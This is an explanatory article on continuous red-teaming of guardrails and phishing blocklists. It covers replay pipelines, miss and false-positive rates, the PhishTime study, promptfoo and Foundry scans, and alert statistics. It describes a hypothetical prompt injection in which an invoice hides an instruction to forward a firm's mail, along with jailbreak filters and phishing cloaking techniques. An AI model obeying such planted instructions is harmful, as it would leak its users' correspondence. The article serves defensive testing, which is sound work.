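# Continuous red-teaming of deployed classifiers, with automated alerts on missed detections

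## How a continuous red-teaming pipeline works

Continuous red-teaming tests a live security filter with real attacks on a schedule, so that its operators can find gaps before attackers use them. These filters are classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as messages, documents or web addresses as harmful or harmless. A classifier is deployed once its verdicts affect real traffic. For example, browsers use phishing blocklists to warn people about fraudulent sites, and chatbot providers use jailbreak filters to catch prompts meant to bypass a language model's safety training. A company whose AI assistant reads email may run a prompt-injection detector, which looks for instructions that an outsider has planted in the text. A classifier, or a set of classifiers and rules, that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs is called a guardrail.

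*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents, which are programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out tasks. The classifier is a smaller language model that reads each request before the agent does and answers with a single word, "allow" or "block". It also checks the agent's reply before the customer sees it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious cyber activity, in addition to the model's own training to refuse. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a flagged request may go to a different model instead of being blocked.

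### Why a passed test goes out of date

Attacks change, so a detector that isn't updated can miss more of them over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and ordinary requests from early 2023, then tested it without updating it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The data are old, and the researchers partly reconstructed how often people used each jailbreak from votes on a sharing website, so the exact rate of increase deserves little weight. The same trend has appeared in production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that a guardrail the security company Sangfor put into service at the end of March 2026 had encountered 15 new threat scenarios that required a repair by June.

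The protected system changes as well. Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool, lists the usual causes in its guide *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*: the provider updates the model, or someone fine-tunes it, edits its prompt or adjusts the guardrail. The software connecting the components can also have faults. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a case in which a detector matched a forbidden pattern but the surrounding framework never passed the match to the blocking step. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) similarly reports that infrastructure bugs worked as jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters. Any of these problems can arise without attackers improving their methods. A release test covers one combination of attacks, model, settings and software, and within weeks the operator is running a different one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly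 treats red-teaming as a continuous part of deployment.

### One payload through the pipeline

In a hypothetical case, a firm has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail and can send replies, and a prompt-injection detector screens the mail first. A researcher publishes a new attack in which an ordinary-looking invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the firm's correspondence to an outside address.

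The firm's pipeline collects the invoice overnight as a payload, meaning one concrete attack input. Research papers and security blogs are common sources of payloads. Swanda, Chang and colleagues describe a nightly collection at Cisco that uses both in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025). Other operators get people to attack the system directly. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a seven-day cycle for the open guardrail HaloGuard, in which outside testers submit attacks for four days and the developers spend three days sorting the successful ones and retraining.

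Next, an analyst confirms that the invoice does what its author claimed. She gives it to a sealed copy of the assistant with the detector switched off, and the assistant forwards the test mailbox. She labels the payload as an attack and records its attack family (hidden instructions in documents), the date and the version of the assistant.

By then, forty more invoices have arrived that differ only in the supplier's name. The pipeline removes these near-duplicates, for instance with a similarity filter, so that a single trick isn't counted forty times in the results.

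The pipeline then replays the invoice by sending it to a test mailbox along the route that real mail takes, and records the detector's verdict. The route matters because a test of the detector alone would have passed in Liao's case. The detector scores the invoice 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm flags anything above 0.80, so the invoice goes through. At the scoring stage, the pipeline compares this verdict with the analyst's label and records a miss, meaning a real attack that the classifier let through. It also checks whether the assistant forwarded anything. The night's misses exceed the firm's limit, so the pipeline sends an engineer an alert with the invoice attached.

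An analyst can fix a missed detection by writing a pattern-matching rule or by retraining the model. Cisco's analysts write rules as a stopgap because retraining takes longer and can change the model's behaviour in unexpected places. Either fix needs testing before it reaches customers. At Uber, a new policy first goes through offline evaluation and human review. It then runs in shadow mode, where it evaluates a sample of live traffic without affecting anyone, before it starts to block a limited share of traffic.

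Finally, the invoice joins the regression set, a fixed collection that the pipeline replays on every run to detect changes in the deployed system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same step for successful attacks once testers have made them reproducible. A separate fresh set holds what the pipeline has collected or generated since the last run. Promptfoo suggests running existing tests daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly, because new tests add variation that can hide a change in the system or look like one.

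The two sets measure different things, and mixing them makes the detector look better than it is. A regression set fills up with attacks that engineers have already fixed, so its miss rate tends to fall even if the detector hasn't improved on new attacks. Pal and colleagues also separate the examples that prompted a repair from those that validate it, and they keep near-duplicates and variants from the same campaign on the same side. Without that rule, a detector that had only learned one supplier's name could pass a test on the other forty invoices.

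### What the pipeline counts

Suppose that the night's run consisted of 200 valid attacks, the invoice among them, and 1,000 harmless messages. These counts are illustrative.

| Input | Replayed | Flagged | Let through | Reached the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid attacks | 200 | 180 | 20 | 6 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | – |

The miss rate is the share of valid replayed attacks that the classifier misses, here 20 / 200, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 10 / 1,000, or 1%. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal against the whole system, here 6 / 200, or 3%. It is lower than the miss rate because other parts of the system stopped 14 of the 20 missed attacks. For example, the assistant may have ignored the planted instruction, or a rule on outgoing mail may have rejected the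 unknown address.

The attack success rate can also be higher than the miss rate. If a software update cuts the link between the detector and the step that blocks attacks, the detector still flags 180 attacks and the miss rate stays at 10%, but all 200 now reach the assistant. If they succeed as often as the 20 did before, 60 reach their goal and the attack success rate is 30%. A team that watched only the miss rate would not notice this failure. On the earlier night, the attack success rate alone would have looked reassuring at 3%, but it depended on the assistant resisting most of the attacks the detector missed, and the next model update might change how the assistant behaves.

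Live traffic alone gives neither number. Uber logs how often its guardrail blocks requests, but Pal and colleagues point out that a block rate is not an error rate, since nobody knows which of the blocked requests should have been blocked. Replay avoids this problem by sending inputs whose correct verdict is already known.

Measuring attack success also requires someone or something to judge whether each attack worked. It is easy to check whether a mailbox was forwarded, but hard to judge whether a chatbot's answer to a harmful question counts as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges from the research literature to the same 1,040 responses from two older open models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and model, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0%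 for the other. One judge graded harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as success but 1.3% when only the top grade did. The human labels came from a single person, so they are only a reference point, but the spread among the judges does not depend on them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic behind such gaps. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

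reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Take the true 3% from the table and a judge that recognises 90% of successes and errs on 5% of failures. It would report about 7.6%, and most of its "successes" would be mistakes. A steady judge at least errs steadily, so a pipeline that keeps the judge fixed can still notice a jump, provided that the system's answers do not change in a way that alters the judge's error rates.

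The number of attempts also has to stay fixed between runs. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. If a team raised the number of retries between two runs, it would record a sharp drop in security that had not happened.

### Two thresholds

The classifier flags any input that scores above its decision threshold, which was 0.80 when it missed the invoice. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would have caught the invoice, but also some harmless mail that scores between 0.70 and 0.80. In the invented run, this might cut misses from 20 to 12 but raise false flags from 10 to 40, which takes the miss rate from 10% to 6% and the false positive rate from 1% to 4%. At 50,000 harmless messages a day, the classifier would wrongly flag 2,000 instead of 500.

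The alert threshold is the number or rate of misses (or of successful attacks) above which the pipeline notifies a person. If 20 attacks get past the firm's detector in a run, a threshold of 15 misses alerts the engineer, but a threshold of 25 does not. Raising the threshold therefore reduces alerts without making the system safer, though teams can be tempted to raise it when a small test set triggers alerts by chance.

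The choice of rate determines which failures trigger an alert. Promptfoo's example configuration sends a message to the team's Slack channel when the attack success rate exceeds 15%. With this setting, a firm would get no alert for the run in the table, where the attack success rate was 3%, but would get one on the night the blocking step failed. An alert on the miss rate, set at 8%, would fire on both nights, but the firm could not tell from the alert alone on which night the blocking step had failed.

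### Why a miss needs a valid label

If the pipeline wrongly labels a harmless input as an attack, it will record a miss when the classifier correctly lets that input through. For example, if a classifier misses 20 of 200 valid attacks, its miss rate is 10%. If the test set also includes 50 mislabelled harmless inputs and the classifier correctly passes them all, the apparent miss rate rises to 28% (70 / 250).

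Collections of "attacks" contain many prompts that aren't valid tests of the classifier. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 deduplicated prompts that an earlier dataset had gathered as jailbreaks, and kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work with any harmful request attached. The rest included long role-play stories, harmful questions with no jailbreak around them, benign or borderline prompts, and instructions to the user on how to use a prompt. Some of those would be fair tests for a different filter, such as one for explicit content, so validity depends on what the classifier is supposed to catch. Academic test sets have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten published prompts that were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule.

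Labels can also become outdated. After a model update, the assistant may ignore the hidden instruction in the invoice every time, even with the detector and the mail rules switched off. The invoice then no longer belongs in the miss rate, but it is worth keeping because a later update could make the attack work again. Rechecking by hand is slow, and Piet and colleagues built an automatic check for jailbreaks. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful question and attaches it to ten other questions that the model normally refuses, each about a different kind of harm. The jailbreak counts as working if the answers cover at least five kinds.

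False misses do damage beyond the chart. An engineer who "repairs" them teaches the classifier to flag harmless input.

### Why the pipeline needs harmless inputs

A pipeline that replays only attacks cannot detect that damage, because every input it sends should be flagged. A detector that flagged all mail would have a miss rate of zero.

Microsoft's customers had a milder version of this problem in February 2026. Exchange Online, the company's hosted email service, quarantined legitimate messages as phishing between 5 and 12 February, according to Microsoft's service notice, *EX1227432* (2026). The notice gave the preliminary cause as an updated rule on web addresses, intended to catch more sophisticated phishing. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) reported that Microsoft had been changing its criteria because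 phishing had become better at avoiding detection. The rule that introduced the fault would probably have done well in a replay of known phishing addresses. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* mentions an earlier case, in May 2025, when a machine-learning model marked messages from Gmail as spam.

Uber's choice of model shows why classifiers should be tested on legitimate requests as well as attacks. On a general set of adversarial requests, the smallest candidate that Pal and colleagues tested wrongly approved 11%, compared with 15% for the model that Uber deployed. But the smaller model also approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set, while the deployed model approved 99% or more.

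Testing only with harmless inputs would be just as misleading. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of guardrails for agents connected to business software, Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2 flagged none of the 110 harmless inputs, but they also flagged none of the 133 attacks.

The harmless set must be labelled at least as carefully as the attack set. Swanda and colleagues note that the data are unworkable if the labelling error rate is higher than the target false positive rate. If a firm wants to verify a rate of 0.1% and one in 200 of its "harmless" messages is really an attack, a flawless detector will appear to have a rate of 0.5%. The set also has to be large. *AgentRedBench* reports zero false flags in 110 inputs, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%. For the invented firm, with its 50,000 daily messages, that would mean as many as 1,350 wrongly flagged every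 day.

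## PhishTime: repeated tests of browser phishing blocklists

Researchers were repeatedly testing phishing blocklists before companies began to put guardrails around language models. A blocklist is a table of addresses, and a classifier decides what goes into it. An automated crawler fetches each suspected page, and the provider's systems judge whether it is phishing. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) tested three blocklists from outside over nine months: Google Safe Browsing, which protects Chrome, Safari and Firefox; Microsoft SmartScreen, which protects Edge and Internet Explorer; and the list in the Opera browser.

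Once a blocklist had caught a test page, it kept the address for at least 29 days, so replaying the same pages at the same addresses would not have tested detection again. PhishTime therefore used a regression set of fixed page designs, built new copies of them in each round, and gave most of the copies new addresses.

### From real phishing reports to test sites

In January 2019 the researchers collected the addresses of live phishing pages that imitated PayPal. The addresses came from an exchange run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, and from phishing emails that people had reported to PayPal. If a blocklist did not yet block an address, the researchers reported it and waited two hours. A provider can miss a page because it does not know about it or because it has checked the page and judged it harmless. The wait filtered out most of the misses where the provider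 did not know about the page.

Of 4,393 addresses, 183 remained. For 96 of these, no blocklist triggered a warning before the site went offline, which happened after about 17 hours on average. The researchers inspected all 183 sites by hand. In 177 cases the link in the email redirected to a different address, and at least 146 sites used cloaking, which shows the phishing page to victims but an error or a harmless page to suspected crawlers. When the researchers used the framework again in August, they found a rarer technique. Eight of the sites that no list had blocked showed nothing until the visitor gave a sign of being human, such as moving the mouse or solving a CAPTCHA.

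The researchers reproduced these techniques on 2,862 harmless copies of PayPal's login page, launched in six rounds between May 2019 and January 2020. Each batch of 54 sites used one configuration, and every round included a batch with no evasion. For most experiments, the researchers reported each address to Google, APWG and four other organisations at the same time, so a site was unlikely to be missed because blocklist operators didn't know its address. Forty virtual machines then checked every site in six desktop browsers at least once every ten minutes for a week.

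### What the six rounds found

| Test sites | Google: blocked, delay | SmartScreen: blocked, delay | Opera: blocked, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 92.9%, 0:57 | 93.2%, 2:48 | 60.5%, 0:55 |
| Basic cloaking, link through a URL shortener | 86.1%, 2:58 | 88.0%, 12:45 | 59.3%, 2:46 |
| Basic cloaking, redirection and a filter against known crawlers | 84.3%, 2:43 | 86.6%, 10:01 | 51.9%, 2:33 |
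| Page waits for a mouse movement or a click | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Page waits for a CAPTCHA | 0% | 42.6%, 3:06 | 0% |

The delays are in hours and minutes. Each is the average of the rounds' median delays and covers only the sites that the list eventually blocked. The text of the paper gives SmartScreen's delay without evasion as 3:47, but the medians for the six rounds support the 2:48 in the table.

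The evasion techniques common in 2019 mostly delayed blocking. They reduced the share of sites blocked by less than the table's averages imply, because all three lists did badly in the third round. That round makes up a sixth of the average for the plain pages but a quarter of the average for the redirected ones, which ran in only four rounds. Over those four rounds, Google blocked 90.7% of the plain pages, so the gap to the most evasive redirected pages shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 6.4, but the difference in delay remains.

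The blocklists failed almost completely against pages that waited for a human action. SmartScreen did block 42.6% of the CAPTCHA pages, but this was partly luck, since it had classified the scrambled code around the CAPTCHA as malware. When the researchers added a filter against known crawlers to the same pages, SmartScreen blocked none of them.

Some test sites opened only in mobile browsers. The desktop version of Google's blocklist detected all of them, but Chrome and Safari on phones, where the victims would have been, showed no warnings for any of these sites.

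The poor results of the third round, in September 2019, show why it was worth repeating the tests of plain pages. Google's list had blocked all 54 pages in both May and July, but in September it blocked only 64.8%, while SmartScreen fell to 61.1% and Opera to 22.2%. The researchers confirmed that their reports had arrived, then relaunched the plain pages and got the same poor result. A side experiment pointed to a likely cause. In each of the first four rounds, they had launched two extra batches, each reported only to PayPal or only to APWG. Google blocked 44.4% of the sites reported only to PayPal in May but 9.3% in September, when PayPal's reports no longer brought crawlers to most of the sites. PayPal acknowledged a fault and fixed it. Results returned to normal in the next round, though Oest and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

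So a fault at one company had apparently weakened three browsers' protection, and someone running a single test would have mistaken the weakened protection for the lists' normal performance. But the repeated tests could only catch large failures. Even a perfect score on 54 sites is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5.4%. And because rounds were one or two months apart, a fault could last for weeks before anyone noticed it.

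### What delay adds to a verdict

If a list takes several hours to block a site, a count made the next day will include that site as a detection, even though the list missed it for the people who visited early. In the following invented example, a tester reports 100 phishing sites at the same moment and checks them after one, six and 24 hours. Real sites like these would attract 1,000 visits over the day, or 10 per site, mostly soon after the emails go out.

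| Check after | Sites blocked | Miss rate | Visits since the previous check | Of these, visits without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 70% | 400 | 280–400 |
| 6 hours | 70 | 30% | 400 | 120–280 |
| 24 hours | 90 | 10% | 200 | 20–60 |

The last column is a range because the checks do not show when in each interval the list blocked the pages. Between 420 and 740 of the 1,000 visitors saw no warning, although the miss rate after a day is only 10%. An alert with a 20% threshold would fire at the first two checks but not the third. The proportions are invented but plausible. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, drawing on earlier research, reports that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before the lists block it.

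Average delay can also mislead if it leaves out the sites that a list never blocked. In December 2019 the researchers compared two ways of reporting a page to Google. For one batch of 54 they submitted only the address, and for the other they used a browser extension that also sent a screenshot and the page's source code. The median delay was 38 minutes with the address alone and more than ten hours with the extension, but Google blocked only 20.4% of the first batch and 90.7% of the second. Most of the address-only sites were never blocked during the week of observation, so a median covering all 54 would be longer than a week. The better method also depended on when a tester checked. The address-only method was ahead after three hours, level with the extension at about five, and behind after a day.

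Both figures are needed, along with the point from which the delay is measured. Oest and colleagues measured from when they reported the site. Measuring from when the attacker launches the site gives longer delays, and measuring from when the address appears in a public feed may give shorter ones. The checks also have to be frequent early on. *INFERMAL* (2025), which measures how long malicious domains survive after a blocklist has named them, checks at 5, 15 and 30 minutes, then hourly up to six hours, and every 12 hours after that. This schedule would suit a team with fewer machines.

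### Testing a classifier that belongs to someone else

A company can test its own guardrail by sending attacks to a test mailbox, but PhishTime had to put convincing phishing pages on the public internet and submit them to systems that were protecting real people.

The PhishTime researchers kept visitors away by using random web addresses and giving the full addresses only to anti-phishing organisations. If someone had still found a page and entered a password, the server would have discarded it. The pages were nevertheless a valid test, because blocklisting depends on what a page shows visitors, and these pages showed a fake PayPal login. PayPal had agreed to the use of its brand, and Google had agreed to the automated reports. The hosting company had also agreed to the sites, which it might otherwise have taken down during a measurement. The researchers kept each round below 1% of the phishing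 that Google detected in the same period, to avoid crowding out reports of real attacks.

After the last round, the researchers sent their findings to PayPal, Google, Opera, Microsoft and Apple, which all acknowledged receipt. Google asked for details of the pages that waited for human action and said it was working on the gap on phones. Opera added new sources of phishing addresses to its list, which also removed the differences between its desktop and mobile warnings. Bitly, the link-shortening company, never replied. In the first round, it had disabled 98.1% of the links in the main redirection experiment, but after the researchers switched to a new account key, it disabled only one more link in the rest of the study.

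The study has no false positive rate, because it contained no harmless control sites.

### Could the providers recognise the test sites?

The companies involved could have recognized the test sites in several ways. The login page looked the same in every round, and all the sites ran on 45 servers. PayPal knew about the study but said this did not affect how it treated individual addresses. Google had given the researchers access to a reporting channel that was not yet public, so it could presumably have traced the reports to them.

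The researchers tried to make the sites hard to single out. They registered the domains six months ahead with a large registrar and sent each emailed report from a different address with different invented details. They showed only harmless content to their monitoring machines so that the checks would not give a site away. Afterwards they checked whether the blocklists were linking the shared servers to phishing, and found that the average delay hardly varied between servers.

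The results are also evidence against special treatment, at least by Google. Google blocked none of the pages that waited for human action, although they were reported through the same channel, so it was not simply listing whatever the researchers reported. It also got no faster at catching the plain page, with a median delay of 44 minutes in the first round and 46 in the last. The researchers' reports could still have had a smaller advantage, such as a quicker first visit from the crawler. Oest and colleagues warn that the study may favour Google, the only one of the three providers to which they reported directly.

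Attackers also recognise and block testers. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found traces of blocked internet addresses in 600 of the phishing kits it examined, which are ready-made packages that criminals use to build their sites. The blocked addresses included those of research institutions that scan the web. A pipeline that visits live phishing pages from a university network may therefore receive an error message, record the site as dead and drop it from the test. Because the dropped sites are the evasive ones, the test would overstate the blocklist's performance.

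### Later measurements

PhishTime grew out of an earlier test, *PhishFarm*, in which Oest, Safaei and colleagues used 2,380 planted sites. Doupé's *Wild Wild Phish* reports that the main PhishFarm experiments took place in 2018, and that the lists blocked 49.4% of the sites without cloaking and 23.0% of those with it. These shares are much lower than PhishTime's, but in 2018 the researchers reported each batch to a single organisation, so many of the misses may only mean that the reports did not reach the other blocklists. Doupé also describes a later test of pages that waited for a human action, with 150 pages for each browser. Chrome and Opera blocked none, and Edge blocked 21.

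Geer and Oest (2021), in *Effectively Monitoring the Health of the Anti-phishing Ecosystem*, argued for recording the delay before blocking for every phishing address that organisations report, because a count of addresses does not show how well blocklists protect people. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* describes a plan to do this in the group's own exchange by recording when each address was reported, when a list blocked it and when the site went offline. It reports no measurements.

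The most recent figures come from real scam sites. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, used an automated investigator to search newly registered domains over 28 days in October 2026 and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. They opened each site in Chrome and Edge as soon as they found it and kept checking for seven days. Over that week, Google's coverage rose from 16.3% to 33.0%, and SmartScreen's from 15.2% to 31.3%.

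These numbers do not show that the lists have become worse since 2019. Most of the sites were fake shops, fraudulent lenders and similar scams that do not ask for a password. Google's coverage at first sight was 44.1% on the 934 sites that did ask for one, compared with 7.9% on the rest. The providers may also not have known about many of the sites by then, whereas most of PhishTime's experiments measured time from when a site was reported to them.

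The rise over the week is harder to interpret. Kaur and colleagues reported every site to the list providers immediately to protect the public, so nobody knows how many the lists would have found unaided. Google confirmed that the reports had helped it identify 83 of the sites, and Microsoft confirmed 74. *PhishLang* (2024) had the same problem. Google's coverage of phishing pages that used JavaScript to evade detection rose from 35% to about 70% after the researchers reported the ones it had missed. Researchers could withhold reports for a random sample of sites and compare the two groups, but that would leave real victims unprotected. With planted sites, they can delay reports without putting anyone at risk.

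## A scheduled scan with an alert: promptfoo and Microsoft Foundry

PhishTime had to build new websites for every round of tests. To test its own chatbot, a company can use ready-made software that generates attacks, sends them on a schedule, judges the replies and notifies someone if too many attacks succeed. Promptfoo offers a tool for this, and Microsoft has built one into Foundry, its platform for developing and running AI applications. With both tools, the customer has to decide how many successful attacks should trigger an alert, and the documentation gives little help.

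### Promptfoo's nightly job

Promptfoo's example tests an online shop's chatbot. The team describes what the chatbot is for and what it must not reveal, then selects six categories of weakness, including leaks of personal data and of the chatbot's own instructions. The tool writes ten tests per category and delivers them with three jailbreak strategies. The first full scan sets a baseline, and GitHub's automation service then runs a scan at 2 a.m. every day. A script divides the number of successful attacks by the number of tests that ended in a verdict. If the result is above 15%, the script stops the job with an error, which triggers a Slack message linking to that night's run.

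A language model judges most of these tests. The team can add custom tests, including ordinary customer questions, which would show if the chatbot had started refusing everyone. Promptfoo's sample has four custom tests. Two search the answer for fixed words, such as the year the company was founded, and in the other two a language model decides whether the chatbot refused. Only the word searches are deterministic, and only if the chatbot gives the same answer each time, although Promptfoo describes the results of custom tests as deterministic. The sample script fails the job when fewer than 95% of the tests pass, so with four tests a single failure fails the job.

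The tool stores the results on the machine that ran the tests. In the nightly job that machine is temporary, so a later step uploads the results to GitHub. But the upload comes after the 15% check, and by default GitHub skips the remaining steps once one fails. On a night with an alert, the engineer would therefore have the job's log but no results file. A team that copies the sample can avoid this by moving the upload before the check.

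The sample job also uses the command that generates tests rather than the one that only reruns them. Unless the team saves the generated tests with its code, the job will probably run a new set each night, but Promptfoo recommends repeating the same tests when comparing results.

The 15% limit applies to the attack success rate, so a team that also wants its guardrail's miss rate has to test the guardrail separately or record whether it flagged each attack.

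### Foundry's scheduled scans

Foundry's AI Red Teaming Agent attacks language models and agents hosted on Microsoft's platform. To test a model, it takes harmful requests from a curated list and rewrites them using PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source attack framework, for example by encoding the text or putting it into the past tense. To test an agent, Foundry first drafts a list of actions the agent must not take, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*. A person checks and edits the list, and Foundry then generates attacks from it. Foundry can also hide instructions in the output of simulated tools, so it could test a mail assistant against the invoice attack.

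The tool uses language models to judge whether a reply is harmful. Microsoft warns that these judgments can vary and include false positives, and recommends reviewing the results before acting on them. For leaks of sensitive data, the tool searches for text in a specific format, such as a bank account number. This check is repeatable, but it does not distinguish real data from invented data (Microsoft, 2025), so an agent that makes up an account number fails the test without having leaked anything.

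The local version stores each conversation with its strategy, risk category, verdict and reason, according to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*. The cloud version removes the attack text from the results so that staff don't have to see harmful material. This makes repairs harder, because an engineer can't add an attack to the regression set without its text.

Microsoft recommends scanning a copy of the system that has production-like resources but serves no customers. Using a copy keeps attacks away from real data, but scanning it won't reveal a fault that exists only in the live system. The scans also contain no harmless inputs, so they can't measure the false positive rate.

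The alerts are less mature than the scans. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Monitor agents with the Agent Monitoring Dashboard* described alerts on response times, the amount of text processed, evaluation scores and red-team findings. But it labelled both scheduled red-team scans and alerts "preview", and Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production workloads. A month earlier, skohlmeier (2026) had announced in *Generally Available* that Foundry's evaluations and monitoring were out of preview and that customers could set alert rules on any evaluation metric. The examples there include answers that the retrieved documents don't support, but no red-team scans. The dashboard documentation suggests investigating when responses take more than ten seconds or fewer than 95% of runs succeed, but it gives no equivalent threshold for successful attacks.

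The size of a scan limits what an alert can detect. In July 2025, the local version sent ten attack prompts in each of four risk categories by default and allowed at most 100 per category. That maximum may no longer apply, because the limits Microsoft listed in April 2026 allow 100,000 rows in one batch evaluation and include no separate maximum for attack prompts. Adding strategies produces more rows but not much more independent evidence. For example, four prompts, each sent as written and in each of four disguises, produce 20 results.

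Customers can choose how often to scan. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests starting with scans every three months for high-risk agents and every six months for the rest, plus extra scans after major changes such as a model upgrade. That may be enough for an audit, but a fault that appears the day after a quarterly scan could go undetected for three months. Extra scans help only if the team knows that something has changed, and the fault at PayPal that weakened the browser blocklists in 2019 was outside the browser makers' own systems.

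### Any changed verdict in a fixed set

A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same score. If a firm replays an unchanged regression set and a verdict differs from the previous night's, the classifier, its decision threshold or the software around it has changed. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, so every changed verdict is worth investigating.

An alert based only on the overall miss rate can fail to fire on such changes. Suppose a regression set has 400 payloads, 12 of which hide instructions in calendar invitations, and an update makes the detector miss all 12. The miss rate rises by only three percentage points, which may not reach the alert threshold. A list of changed verdicts would show 12 new misses from one attack family.

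The list should also include attacks that the detector has started to catch. Promptfoo recommends investigating sudden falls in the attack success rate as well as rises, and a detector that suddenly catches everything may be flagging harmless mail too. Saving the scores gives earlier warning of missed attacks. If a payload's score falls from 0.95 to 0.82, the detector still catches it because the firm's decision threshold is 0.80, but another small change could let it through.

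Some classifiers can give different verdicts on the same payload. Those built on language models may generate their output partly at random, and small numerical differences between machines can change the verdict on a payload close to the threshold. The team can measure this by replaying the whole set twice in one night and counting the verdicts that differ.

### Thirty fresh payloads a night

A fresh set contains different attacks each night, so the number of misses varies even if the classifier stays the same. The calculations in the rest of this section are illustrative and assume that a classifier usually misses 5% of fresh payloads, that the pipeline sends 30 a night, and that it alerts someone at five or more misses. They also assume that the payloads are independent, so missing one doesn't make missing another more likely, which wouldn't hold if some were near-duplicates.

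With n payloads and a miss rate of p, the probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k payloads from n. The classifier misses 1.5 payloads a night on average. The probabilities of zero to four misses add up to 98.4%, so five or more occur by chance on about 1.6% of nights, or roughly six times a year. If the true miss rate doubles to 10%, five or more misses occur on only about 18% of nights. On average, nearly six nights would pass before the alert caught the doubling.

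A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alerts. An alert at four misses would catch the doubling on 35% of nights but cause 22 false alerts a year. An alert at six misses would cause about one false alert a year but catch the doubling on only 7% of nights. Large failures are much easier to catch. If the miss rate jumped to 30%, the five-miss alert would fire on 97% of nights.

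Promptfoo's 15% threshold is very conservative by comparison. Counting only its 60 basic tests, at least ten attacks must succeed to trigger the alert. If the usual success rate is 5%, a nightly scan would give a false alert about once in four years. But a doubling to 10% would trigger the alert on only 7% of nights, and a tripling to 15% on fewer than half.

Separate alerts for each attack family help engineers find the problem, but they also make false alerts more likely. With 20 families, 30 fresh payloads for each and the five-miss rule, the probability of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.9844^20, or about 27% a night, which is nearly 100 nights a year. Raising the threshold to seven misses reduces this to about four nights a year, but the alert would then catch a doubled miss rate in one family on only 2.6% of nights.

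The team can also set an alert on total misses across all 600 payloads. A threshold of 45 would give a false alarm about one night in 200, and if the miss rate doubled in every family at once, it would catch the change on about 98% of nights. It would rarely catch a doubling in a single family, which adds only 1.5 misses to the usual 30.

### Combining several nights

Pooling nights is another way to get a larger sample. Over a week, the 30 nightly payloads become 210, of which the classifier would usually miss 10 or 11. An alert set to trigger at 18 misses would give a false alert about once a year and would catch a doubling of the miss rate that lasted the whole week 79% of the time. The five-miss nightly rule has a 74% chance of catching the same doubling at least once in seven nights, but it gives six times as many false alerts. The drawback of pooling is that after a sudden failure on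 Monday, the firm might not get an alert until Sunday.

A cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, updates every night without forgetting the previous ones. The pipeline keeps a running score, adds the night's misses and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the result is negative, it sets the score to zero. With an allowance of two misses, the score after night t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + misses on night t − 2).

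The allowance lies between the 1.5 misses expected at the usual rate and the three expected if that rate doubles. The score therefore tends to fall back to zero at the usual rate, but rises by about one a night if the rate doubles. When the score reaches seven, the pipeline sends an alert and resets the score to zero.

Suppose the classifier misses 3, 1, 4, 2, 4, 3 and 4 payloads on seven consecutive nights. The chart's scores are 1, 0, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it produces an alert on the seventh night. The five-miss rule would have produced none, although the classifier missed 10% of the week's payloads.

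| Alert rule | False alerts a year | Average nights to catch a doubling | Chance of catching a jump to 30% on the first night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five misses in a night | 5.7 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Six misses in a night | 1.2 | 13.7 | 92% |
| 18 misses in a week | 1.0 | 9 | None before the week ends |
| Cumulative sum reaches seven | 0.9 | 7.4 | 57% |

The weekly figure assumes that the doubling starts at the beginning of a week, and the cumulative-sum figures assume that the score starts at zero. Among the rules with about one false alert a year, the cumulative sum catches a small, lasting deterioration fastest. It catches a sudden failure more slowly than the nightly rules, so it makes sense to combine it with a nightly alert at seven misses. That alert would be false about once in five years and would catch a jump to 30% on the first night 84% of the time.

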